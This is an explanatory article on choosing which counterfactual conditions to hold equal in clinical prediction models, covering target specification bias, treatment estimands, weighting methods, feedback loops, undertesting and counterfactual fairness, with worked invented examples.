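# Choosing which counterfactual conditions to equalise across patient groups in clinical prediction

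## Clinical predictions, their labels and the conditions they assume

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and existing illnesses, to estimate something not yet known, usually the chance that the patient has a disease or will die within some period. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to test, treat or admit to hospital, and health services use them to allocate scarce resources. Developers build most of these models from the records of past patients, which show how people fared under the care they received. But the person making the decision often wants to know how patients would fare under other conditions, for example if they all received the same care. To predict that, someone has to choose which conditions to assume are equal, and across which patients.

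A well-known example comes from a project in the United States in the mid-1990s that aimed to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would cost less and be more comfortable for the patients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 states, about 11% of whom died. Each model used up to 46 findings from the start of a patient's stay to estimate the chance of surviving it. Doctors could then send home the patients with a very good chance and admit the others.

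A rule-learning program in the same project produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 conference paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that the rule described a real pattern. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that allocated beds by the estimates would have given asthmatic patients low priority, and those it sent home would have lost the treatment that had made their estimated risk low.

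The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one set of records, it had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every patient who died had a higher estimated risk than every patient who lived. The team still did not use the network on patients, because they assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too and they could not see what else it had learned. Their worry was reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to the 14,199 records, asthma again appeared to protect patients, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

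Invented figures show how a dangerous condition can look protective. Suppose that 8% of asthmatic patients die if they go to intensive care and 20% if they go to an ordinary ward, against 6% and 12% of other patients. Asthma then makes pneumonia more dangerous in either place. But if doctors send 90% of asthmatic patients to intensive care and only 10% of the others, 9.2% of asthmatic patients die and 11.4% of the rest. What a model estimates from such records is a weighted average:

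P(death | patient) = the sum, over each kind of care, of P(death | patient, care) × P(care | patient)

The last factor describes doctors' habits, so a model that fits the records well has to learn those habits along with the facts about lungs.

The *label* is the recorded outcome or diagnosis on which developers train and test a model, here whether the patient died in hospital. The *target variable* is what the decision maker wants to know about a patient, as the decision maker defines it. The doctors in the pneumonia project wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if care did not vary with the patient's history. Care did vary, so "the same care for all" is a *counterfactual condition*, a circumstance that did not hold but that one assumes when making the prediction. To *equalise* a condition is to assume it is the same for all the patients or groups compared. Tal (2023), in *Target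 specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, sees no reason to think that anyone miscounted the deaths. The labels were correct, but they recorded deaths under care that varied with the patient's history, which was not the target variable. Tal calls a systematic gap between the label and the target variable *target specification bias*.

The project's members knew about the gap in general terms. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, wrote that a model built only on inpatients had learned to identify a low risk of *inpatient* death. Cooper and colleagues stated that the plan required assuming that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This assumption fails for asthma. Lasko, Strobl and Stead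 (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, wrote that the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive without it.

### "All other things being equal"

Tal describes what the doctors wanted as *ceteris paribus* mortality, or mortality with all other things equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, many philosophers have argued that scientific laws hedged in this way lack testable content. For example, someone who claims that asthma raises the risk of death, other things being equal, can respond to evidence of a hospital where asthmatic patients do well by saying that some other thing was not equal. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies which other things must be equal.

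For pneumonia, the list is harder to write than it looks because several levels of care would satisfy Tal's supposition that all patients receive care of the same quality. In the invented figures above, asthma adds two percentage points to the risk of death if everyone goes to intensive care and eight if everyone goes to an ordinary ward. The project was about a third option, treatment at home, and its records included no patients treated there from the start.

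In a later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the doctors qualified their explanation with "probably" and that it had a second part: people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. If that is right, equal treatment in hospital would leave part of their advantage in place. Whether to remove the rest depends on the decision the prediction is meant to inform. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient who has already arrived should keep the early arrival in the prediction, because it bears on how ill the patient is now. A planner who wants to know how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma in general may want to assume that everyone arrives equally soon.

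There is no reason to equalise certain conditions. Tal's example is asking what diagnosis a child with asthma would have received as an adult. Some modellers do state which conditions they equalise, which lets readers see the choice and dispute it. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) proposes predicting whether a patient would receive a diagnosis if the health service made testing decisions as it does for the better-served group at the same stage of disease. The resulting score excludes differences in testing but keeps real differences in risk, including those with social causes.

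### From the target variable to the recorded data

Decision makers can seldom observe a target variable, so developers need a substitute that they can record. Tal describes a chain from the target variable to the intended label, the actual label and the recorded data. In the pneumonia project, the target variable was the risk of death under equal care. The natural intended label was whether the patient in fact died of the illness. Cooper and colleagues used a narrower actual label, counting patients as dead only if they died in hospital within 60 days. The recorded data were the entries that trained staff had copied from the medical notes.

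A different error can enter at each step. *Data acquisition error* enters at the lowest step, as when a clerk records a positive test result as negative. *Label bias* is a gap between the intended and the actual label. Tal gives the example of a test that misses a disease the patient has. The pneumonia records could include another case, since a patient who went home and died a week later counted as alive.

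Target specification bias enters at the top step and would remain even if the steps below it were perfect. Tal illustrates it with skin cancer as well as asthma. Doctors in the United States typically diagnose skin cancer at a later stage in Black patients than in white patients, so early cancers in Black patients may be scarce in a collection of biopsies even if every biopsy result is right. A doctor using a screening tool wants to know what diagnosis the patient would have received if diagnosis worked equally well for both groups. The unequal care was unjust in this case and good medicine in the asthma case, but the labels do not match the target in either. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Tal adds that the bias tends to become more pronounced as data improve, because the effect of the care is real.

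*Proxy bias* is closely related to target specification bias. It arises when the label and the target variable are different kinds of thing, as when developers use the cost of a patient's care to stand for the severity of the illness. Recording severity instead of cost can remove proxy bias but not target specification bias, because severity as it developed under unequal care still differs from what it would have been under equal care.

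The border with label bias is less firm than the chain suggests, as a study of heart attacks shows. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity). The label was whether doctors went on to reopen or bypass a coronary artery, and it existed only for patients whose arteries doctors had chosen to examine with a catheter. The models scored an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770 among these patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing, among patients whom doctors had not tested. Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to the doctors' choices. Doctors test a patient with a harmless-looking ECG only if something else, such as the symptoms, is alarming, so among tested patients a harmless-looking ECG can be associated with disease.

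The comparison is imperfect because Schubert and colleagues had to use a different outcome for untested patients, major heart events within 30 days. But models they trained only on kinds of heart attack visible in the ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, so the change of outcome is unlikely to explain the whole fall. On Tal's account, the problem could be either label bias or target specification bias. Tal classes unrepresentative samples as label bias, but also gives a patient's risk "if diagnostic testing were not selective" as a typical counterfactual target. The second description seems more useful because it specifies which condition to equalise.

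### The comparison with clocks

Tal takes the remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. Physicists define the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom, and the definition assumes an atom undisturbed by fields, heat radiation or neighbouring atoms. No laboratory can achieve these conditions, so the dozen or so atomic clocks that serve as the world's primary standards tick at slightly different rates, and metrologists regard none of them as exactly right. They estimate how far the conditions in each clock depart from the definition. For instance, they run a clock at several densities of caesium and calculate what its frequency would be at zero density. They add the uncertainty of this calculation to the clock's stated uncertainty. When they check a less accurate clock against a primary standard, they allow for the standard's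 own errors so that these do not carry over to the other clock.

On this view, a hospital's labels indicate the target variable in the way that one particular clock indicates the time. Developers usually report how well a model reproduces the labels, which Tal calls the label-matching conception of accuracy. Tal would have them report how close the model's predictions come to the target variable, with a margin of uncertainty.

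The comparison is a persuasive account of what accuracy means, but medicine can't fully put it into practice. Physicists share one definition of the second and can vary the density of caesium at will, whereas doctors have no agreed definition of "the same care". Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have settled the pneumonia question, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out because some severely ill patients would have been sent home and fared worse. Tal concedes that machine learning's methods for reporting this kind of accuracy are still at an early stage.

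### Accuracy, fairness and what actually happened

Tal argues that the trade-off machine learning researchers often see between fairness and accuracy can disappear when accuracy means closeness to the target variable. If accuracy means agreement with the labels, any adjustment that moves predictions away from the labels for the sake of fairness counts as a loss. In the pneumonia model, however, raising the estimated risk of asthmatic patients brings the estimates closer to what the doctors wanted to know, and it also makes the allocation of beds fairer because they go to the patients with greater medical need.

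It does so only because the decision makers have already written their idea of fairness into the target. Tal acknowledges this and adds that they must still work out what they mean by fairness. People who disagree about that will also disagree about the target. The correction must also be a good one, and the usual correction for asthma is crude. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term from the model or redrawing it by hand so that asthma adds to the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthmatic patients an average risk. Lasko and colleagues object that such edits leave the model estimating the wrong quantity. An average risk is surely safer than a low one, but it is not an estimate of how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care. Methods for producing that estimate need assumptions that a hand edit leaves unstated.

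A more basic objection is that a model should be judged only against what happened. On this view, machine learning finds patterns in the world as it is, so a model is accurate if it reproduces correct labels in new patients from the same population. Tal replies that this mistakes the intended label for the target variable. Even flawless death records are a proxy for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, and whether they are a good proxy depends on how the decision maker has defined that quantity.

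The answer works for hospital admission, but some decision makers do want to know what will happen under current care. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that has to set prices and put money aside for the patients who will survive. The company does better with the asthma pattern left in, so the original model was right for that purpose.

When the prediction guides treatment, the objection is weaker by its own standard, because a model built on past records also assumes a condition, that doctors will go on treating patients as they did. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call the result a risk "under current care". Their example from current practice is QRISK3, which British family doctors use to decide who should start on statins to prevent heart disease. Its developers ignored the statins that patients began taking during the ten years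 of follow-up, so a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people later received treatment. If a doctor withholds treatment because of the low figure, care changes and the figure no longer holds. If a hospital had sent its asthmatic pneumonia patients home, its next death records would probably have shown that the model was wrong.

If no one chooses a counterfactual condition, the prediction therefore assumes past care. That assumption suits the insurer but could have led to the asthmatic patient's death. Tal asks decision makers and developers to state what must stay equal, and calls for consultation where patients, doctors, insurers and officials want different things. A remaining question is who should decide what a prediction holds equal, and on what grounds.

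## Predicting outcomes as if everyone received the same care

To replace past care with some other condition, developers first have to say exactly what care they are assuming. They do this by naming a *treatment strategy*, a rule such as "start the drug today and keep taking it" or "never start it". Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, write the risk under a strategy *a* as

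Rᵃ(t | X) = P(Tᵃ ≤ t | X)

X is what the doctor knows about the patient at the time of the prediction, and Tᵃ is when the event, such as death, would happen if the patient followed strategy *a*. The formula gives the chance that a patient with these characteristics would have the event by time *t* under that strategy. This chance can differ from the risk among patients who actually followed the strategy, because doctors choose whom to treat, often for reasons not included in X.

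An invented example shows how much this can matter. Without treatment, 20% of the patients in group A would die within a year, and 12% of those in group B. Treatment cuts the risk by 60%, to 8% and 4.8%. Doctors treat 80% of group A and 10% of group B, and within each group they choose whom to treat at random. The recorded risks are then:

Group A: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 20% = 10.4%

Group B: 0.1 × 4.8% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.3%

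As with asthma in the pneumonia records, a model that fits these records perfectly ranks the groups in the wrong order. A hospital that gave priority to patients with the highest estimated risks would favour group B, although treatment prevents 12 deaths per 100 patients in group A and about 7 in group B. Group A has the higher risk both if everyone receives treatment and if no one does, so equalising treatment either way corrects the order.

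A doctor may need to know more than how much each patient would gain from treatment. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, describe two patients who would gain equally from an invasive procedure. Their doctor may still advise them differently if one has a good chance of recovering without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) places predictions of outcomes under a stated treatment between ordinary risk prediction and treatment policies, which pick the action with the best expected outcome.

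### Four kinds of risk

Patients often start treatment after the prediction is made, so developers have to decide how to account for it. A *prediction estimand* is an exact statement of the quantity a model predicts, including the assumptions about treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes four that are in common use. In the formulas below, T is the time to the event and V is the time to the start of treatment.

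The *ignore treatment* estimand, P(T ≤ t | X), is the risk under current care, as in QRISK3. It counts the event regardless of any earlier treatment, and suits a patient who wants to know what to expect. The *composite* estimand, P(min(T, V) ≤ t | X), counts the event or the start of treatment, whichever comes first. Planners can use it to estimate how long patients will stay alive and on dialysis. Heart researchers use it when an urgent operation probably prevented a heart attack.

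For people on a transplant waiting list, the relevant risk is often that of dying before an organ arrives, which is the *while untreated* estimand, P(T ≤ t, T < V | X). The *hypothetical* estimand, P(T⁰ ≤ t | X), is the risk if treatment never started, and it is the one to use when deciding whether to start. For example, a couple considering IVF would want to know their chance of conceiving naturally.

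Van Geloven and colleagues estimated all four for 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis between 1997 and 2007, with death as the event and a kidney transplant as the treatment. The table gives their ten-year figures for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, next to those for the two invented groups if treatment starts immediately after the prediction.

| Estimand | Dialysis patient aged 50 | Group A | Group B |
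|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | 43% | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| Composite | 95% | 84% | 20.8% |
| While untreated | 34% | 4% | 10.8% |
| Hypothetical (never treated) | 59–62% | 20% | 12% |

The dialysis model used only age and type of dialysis, and van Geloven and colleagues did not intend it for clinical use. But it shows that the same patient can have a ten-year risk of 34% or 62%, depending on how risk is defined. Group A looks safest when judged by the while-untreated risk, because doctors treat most of its members before the outcome can occur.

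Only the hypothetical estimand equalises treatment. The other three assume that treatment will go to the same kinds of patient as before, so they cannot guide the decision to start treatment. Reports of published models often omit the choice of estimand. A review of 16 models of survival on dialysis found no description of how transplants were handled for five of them, so readers cannot tell which risk those five predict.

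### Estimating outcomes under care that patients did not receive

Shortcuts such as looking only at untreated patients or adding treatment to the model as one more predictor can give misleading results. *The risks of risk assessment*, by van Geloven and colleagues, gives an example using a heart-risk model from New Zealand's PREDICT study. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model predicted a five-year risk of 11%. When the researchers changed only the entry for the drugs, the predicted risk fell to 8%, but stopping the drugs would be unlikely to lower her actual risk. The prediction is higher with the drugs because doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease and was not included in the model.

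The same thing can happen in group A if doctors treat the sickest patients first. Suppose the group has 2,000 patients. Half are severely ill, with a 30% risk of dying without treatment, and half are mildly ill, with a 10% risk. Doctors treat 95% of the severe cases and 65% of the mild ones, which is still 80% overall. That leaves 50 untreated severe cases, of whom 15 die, and 350 untreated mild cases, of whom 35 die. The death rate among untreated patients is 12.5%, below the 20% that would die if no one received treatment.

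*Inverse probability weighting* corrects this by counting each untreated patient more than once, to represent similar patients whom doctors treated. Only one severe case in 20 went untreated, so each of those patients counts 20 times, and each untreated mild case counts about 2.9 times. The weighted total is 400 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 20%. *G-computation* gives the same figure. It estimates the risk of untreated patients at each level of severity, assigns that risk to everyone at that level, treated or not, and averages the results. If doctors make treatment decisions as a patient's measurements change over months, both methods also need those later measurements.

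Developers may not be allowed to use a demographic attribute in the finished model, but if it influenced past treatment, leaving it out of the training data brings the bias back. If groups A and B each have 1,000 patients and treatment is random within each group, a model that ignores group membership estimates the risk of death without treatment from the 148 deaths among 1,100 untreated patients, which gives 13.5%. The correct average across both groups is 16%.

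Coston and colleagues propose training in two stages. The first model estimates outcomes under the chosen treatment from all relevant facts, including the attribute. The second predicts those estimates from the permitted facts alone. A "doubly robust" version also models who received treatment, and uses that model to correct errors in the first. In a test on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, the estimated mean squared error was 0.290 for the usual method, 0.249 for the two-stage method and 0.248 for the doubly robust one.

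Developers can also multiply a patient's untreated risk by the treatment effect estimated in randomised trials. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) found 13 papers on such methods, of which three drew on trial results and ten used only observational records. Randomisation prevents doctors' treatment choices from biasing the estimated effect, but trial participants may differ from ordinary patients. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* (2025) therefore combines a trial with an observational database that covers the same treatment and outcome.

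The starting risk also has to be the risk without treatment. If developers multiply group A's recorded risk of 10.4% by the trial effect, they get 4.2%, about half the true risk under treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) covers predictions that doctors repeat as a patient's treatment changes. It also warns that the results are only as accurate as the treatment effects used to calculate them.

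### Assumptions that can fail in one group and hold in another

Estimates from observational records need three main assumptions. The first is *no unmeasured confounding*, which means the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It fails if, for example, doctors acted on an impression of the patient that nobody wrote down. No statistical test on the same data can confirm this assumption, so developers have to ask the people who made the decisions. The second is *overlap*, which means some patients of every kind received the treatment and some did not. The third is a *well-defined treatment*. "Lower blood pressure", for example, may have different effects depending on whether a patient achieves it by diet or exercise.

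All three can fail more badly in one group than in another. Suppose group B also has 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill with an untreated risk of 18% and half mildly ill with a risk of 6%. Doctors treat 15% of the severe cases and 5% of the mild ones. If the records omit severity, the estimated untreated risk is 11.7% in group B, close to the true 12%, but 12.5% in group A, where the true risk is 20%. Doctors favoured the sickest patients in both groups, but omitting severity biases the estimate far more in group A because they treated most of its patients. The estimated gap between the groups is therefore less than one percentage point, while the true gap is eight.

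Overlap is also weaker in group A. Even if the records include severity, the estimate for severe cases relies on 50 untreated people to represent 1,000. One more death among those 50 would raise the estimate for the whole group by one percentage point, compared with 0.06 points in group B. The third assumption may not hold, because "treatment" may mean a specialist centre for one group and a small local hospital for the other, in which case a prediction that assumes treatment for everyone would not assume the same care.

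### A comparison of methods in New Zealand

In *Making predictions under interventions*, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024) used the records of 453,451 people in the PREDICT study to compare three ways of predicting five-year risk of cardiovascular disease after a change such as giving up smoking. They first refitted the study's risk model. They then either changed the relevant entry in the model, estimated the effect of the change from the study's own data by weighting, or took the effect from published research. The table shows the estimated risk after each change divided by the risk without it, so a figure below 1 means the change lowers the estimated risk.

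| Change | Changing the model's inputs | Weighting | Published effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Starting blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Starting cholesterol-lowering drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The methods roughly agree about smoking. For blood pressure drugs, both methods that relied on the study's own data suggest that treatment raises the risk, which decades of trials contradict. Lin and colleagues think unmeasured confounding is almost certainly the cause. Chance may also contribute, because the 95% confidence interval for the weighted estimate (0.69 to 1.62) includes the trial result.

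The weighted analysis also left out most of the cohort, because it could include only the 110,250 people who came back for another assessment within two years. Of these, 29% had diabetes, compared with 5% of the rest. Lin and colleagues added weights to correct for this difference, but the correction again depends on having recorded the right variables.

The study reports results by sex, age and ethnicity, but these are little evidence of whether treatment works equally well in each group, because Lin and colleagues applied one relative effect to everyone. Any difference between groups therefore comes from the starting risk. For example, giving up smoking lowers the median risk by a weighted estimate of 2.0 percentage points in people over 50 and 0.8 points in younger people. The starting risks were also risks under usual care, since some people began treatment during follow-up.

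### Checking predictions about care that patients did not receive

Developers normally test a model by comparing its predictions with what happened. They cannot do this for a patient who received a transplant if the model predicted what would have happened without one. According to Keogh and Van Geloven, none of the 13 studies in the 2021 review had assessed how well such predictions performed.

They solve this by building a test set in which everyone follows the strategy in question. To test predictions of survival without a transplant, they stop following each patient at transplant and give more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those removed. In simulations, this recovered the model's true performance when the assumptions held. Testing the model only on patients who happened to follow the strategy, without weighting, gave wrong answers, and in one case made a good model look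 worse than assigning everyone the average risk. When the simulations broke an assumption, the weighted method was also biased, but less so than the unweighted test in 58 of 64 comparisons.

Keogh and Van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the waiting list for a liver transplant in the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. They used 70% of the data to build their models and 30% to test them. The models predicted the risk of death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, and both figures were close to the weighted outcomes.

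The models differed much more in how well they ranked patients by risk. The c-index, which uses the same scale as the AUC, is the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the event first had the higher predicted risk. It was 0.749 for predictions without a transplant but only 0.561 for predictions with one, so a ranking by the difference between the two risks would depend mostly on how patients would fare without a transplant. The test can't rule out hidden confounding either, because its weights depend on the same kinds of assumption as the models.

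Fairness checks have the same problem, as the two invented groups show. Suppose each group has 10,000 patients and a perfect model flags exactly those who would die without treatment, 2,000 in group A and 1,200 in group B. Treatment saves 960 of the flagged patients in A and 72 in B, and each of these survivors looks like a false alarm in the records. The perfect model therefore appears to have a false positive rate of 10.7% in group A and 0.8% in group B.

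Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, avoid this by comparing error rates as they would have been if no one had received treatment. They also compare groups defined by several attributes, such as older Black patients, because a model can work acceptably for each attribute separately and still work poorly for people with a particular combination. They summarise the differences in error rates between all pairs of groups by their average, maximum and variance.

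Wastvedt and colleagues tested a COVID-19 model that a health system in the American Midwest had used to help decide which patients to transfer to its dedicated COVID-19 hospitals. The test covered 3,519 patients in six groups, defined by two age bands and three racial categories. With a tolerance of 0.1, the average and maximum indicated unfairness but the variance did not. Most of the difference was between older and younger patients, with some differences by race within each age band. Small numbers limited what the researchers could say about particular groups, and they could not calculate a confidence interval for the false negative rate among younger Black patients.

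### Feedback loops

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, it changes the outcomes that it will later use to check or update the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients no longer receive ECMO, so more of them die. When developers retrain the model on the next five years of records, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for these patients.

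In the second case, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk, and the better the treatment works, the less accurate the model looks. A hospital that judged the model by ordinary accuracy might switch it off even though it was saving lives.

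Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use a model or do without it, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment also helps, since it separates a patient's prognosis from the hospital's policy. But it works best if developers start before hospitals stop giving the treatment to a whole group of patients. Once no stem-cell patients receive ECMO, there is no overlap left, and new records can't show how such patients would do on it.

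### Diagnosis as if doctors tested everyone equally well

Unequal testing distorts diagnoses much as unequal treatment distorts outcomes. The corresponding target is the diagnosis a patient would receive if doctors tested everyone with the same symptoms equally well. For many diseases, a label exists only if someone ordered a test, and Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that developers often record untested patients as healthy. Suppose 10% of each of two groups has a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other at random. The records will show rates of 8% and 4%. A model trained on these records will underestimate risk in both groups, especially the one that doctors test less.

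Leaving out untested patients does not solve the problem. Schubert and colleagues' heart models did worse than guessing among these patients. The weakest model predicted unstable angina, which need not show on an ECG, and had an AUC of 0.310 among untested patients. The team's simulations suggest that more data would not help, because a model can do worse than guessing among untested patients even if it estimates the risk among tested patients perfectly.

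Untested patients also make it hard to judge how a model would perform elsewhere. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines intensive care data in which a result exists only if a clinician ordered the relevant blood test within 12 or 24 hours. In simulations based on these data, correcting only for missing results, or only for differences between hospitals' patients, could produce misleading estimates of a model's performance.

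The best evidence on what records miss comes from people who were tested whether or not they needed it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied 186,449 volunteers in UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from everyone who enrolled. Of the volunteers whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the disease. The equivalent figures were 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. The researchers then trained models to choose which 10% of people without a diagnosis to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than models trained on the blood results.

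For diabetes, the whole difference between the models was among non-white participants. The model trained on blood results found 89% of their unrecorded cases, compared with 32% for the model trained on diagnoses, largely because it selected 74% of non-white participants for testing instead of 26%. In both models, only about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetes range. The test itself may also explain part of the gap, because it can give higher readings in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar.

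Anaemia showed the opposite pattern. Among people with low haemoglobin and no earlier record of anaemia, the share whose doctors recorded it within five years was 14 percentage points higher in non-white participants than in white ones, and 11 points higher in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived. Developers therefore can't assume that the disadvantaged group is always underdiagnosed. They also can't safely rely on later diagnoses to show who has anaemia, because the model that best predicted those diagnoses, of the ones Jeong and colleagues compared, was the worst at finding people who already had low haemoglobin.

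Most health services have no such universal tests, so correcting the records requires assumptions about who went untested. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) developed an algorithm that estimates the missing diagnoses while allowing for different testing rates. On synthetic data and a sepsis task, it reduced bias without ranking patients less accurately.

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* presents a more recent method, which uses the stage of disease at diagnosis. In its model, patients move from no disease to an early stage and then a late one, and only a test reveals the stage. If one group's cases are usually found late, the model infers that doctors missed early cases in that group. It then estimates who would have been diagnosed at the better-tested group's rate, and developers train the final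 prediction model on these adjusted labels.

In simulations with 50,000 patients, a standard model predicted too few diagnoses in the undertested group. The ratio of observed to predicted diagnoses was 1.34, and the correction reduced it to 1.02. The researchers also applied the method to kidney disease in British health records, where diabetes was the main influence on testing. The odds of a urine test for kidney damage within six months were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for others. Predicting diagnoses in people without diabetes as if doctors tested them as often as people with diabetes improved the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. Nobody observed the extra diagnoses that more testing would have produced, so the 1.01 presumably depends on the method's own estimate of them.

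The method assumes that tests are always right, that the disease progresses at the same rate in everyone, and that doctors test late-stage patients equally often in every group. In simulations that violated the first or second assumption, the corrected model still outperformed the standard one. The third assumption seems the most doubtful where a group has poor access to care in general. If its members go untested even when they are very ill, the method will underestimate how much disease the group has.

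## Predicting as if the patient belonged to another group

Predicting outcomes under equal care means changing what doctors do and leaving the patients as they are. One can also do the reverse and ask what a model would have predicted if a Black patient had been white, or a woman had been a man. If this prediction differs from the one the patient received, the patient may have grounds to call the original unfair.

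Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a definition. A prediction has *counterfactual fairness* if it would stay the same had the person's demographic attribute, such as race or sex, been different:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the attribute, X is everything else on record and Ŷ is the model's prediction. Ŷ(a′) is what the model would have predicted for the same person if the attribute had been a′ instead of a. Everything the attribute influences has to change with it. For example, if a patient's family had been richer, the patient might have had a different doctor, and so a different medical record.

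### The calculation in three steps

Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, give a medical example, a model that predicts whether patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. People in one socioeconomic group visit emergency departments more often than others, because they have trouble getting to see a family doctor and not because they are frailer. Some invented figures make it possible to do the calculation. The group and the rest of the population are equal in size, and half of each is frail. Nobody records frailty, but it affects both the number of emergency visits in the past six months and the risk of readmission:

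Visits = 2 + 2 × frail + 2 × group

Risk = 8% + 8% × frail

"Frail" and "group" each equal 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model that uses only the number of visits predicts 8% for two visits and 16% for six. It predicts 12% for four visits, because half of the patients with four visits are robust members of the group and half are frail people outside it.

To check the prediction for a member of the group with four visits, Kusner and colleagues' method goes through three steps:

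1. Infer the background factors. Two of the four visits come from belonging to the group, so the patient must be robust.
2. Change the attribute. The patient is now outside the group, but still robust.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute. The patient would have made two visits, and the model would have predicted 8% instead of 12%.

The visits-only model is therefore not counterfactually fair. A model that uses both visits and group membership can identify the patient as robust, and predicts 8% in both cases. Leaving out group membership caused the unfairness here. Kusner and colleagues prove the same point for linear models, using a car insurance example in which members of one race prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else.

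Developers can seldom work out a background factor exactly from real records, so the first step usually gives a range of possible values with a probability for each. They could avoid the calculation by using only facts that the attribute does not influence, but few facts in a medical record are likely to qualify. Counterfactual fairness can also reduce accuracy. In a test on 21,790 American law students, the typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.873 for a model that used all the facts, and 0.918 or 0.929 for the fair models, depending on the causal assumptions.

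### An alternative for clinical risk

In the example so far, belonging to the group has no effect on the risk itself. Now suppose it adds four percentage points, three because members get fewer follow-up appointments and one because more of them live alone. A robust patient's risk is then 12% inside the group and 8% outside it. Counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction for both, and 10% gives the smallest squared error. That is too low for members of the group, who might miss a nurse's visit that would have kept them out of hospital.

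Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, use this kind of reasoning to reject the requirement in many clinical tasks. They want patients to benefit equally from a prediction whatever their group, but counterfactual fairness ensures this only if everyone prefers a positive prediction, correct or not. A loan applicant may want to be rated a good risk regardless, but most patients need an accurate estimate. If it is too low, an illness may go untreated, and if it is too high, the patient may have side effects from unnecessary treatment.

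Their alternative, *individual equalised counterfactual odds*, requires equal predictions only where the outcome would also be the same:

P(Ŷ(a) | X = x, A = a, Y(a) = y) = P(Ŷ(a′) | X = x, A = a, Y(a′) = y)

Y(a) is the patient's outcome with their actual attribute, and Y(a′) is their outcome with the attribute changed. Of 100 robust members of the group, 12 will return to hospital, and 8 would have returned if they were not members. If those 8 are among the 12, the outcome depends on group membership for only four people. A perfect model, which flagged exactly the patients who return, would meet Pfohl and colleagues' criterion but not Kusner and colleagues', because its prediction for those four would change if their group membership did.

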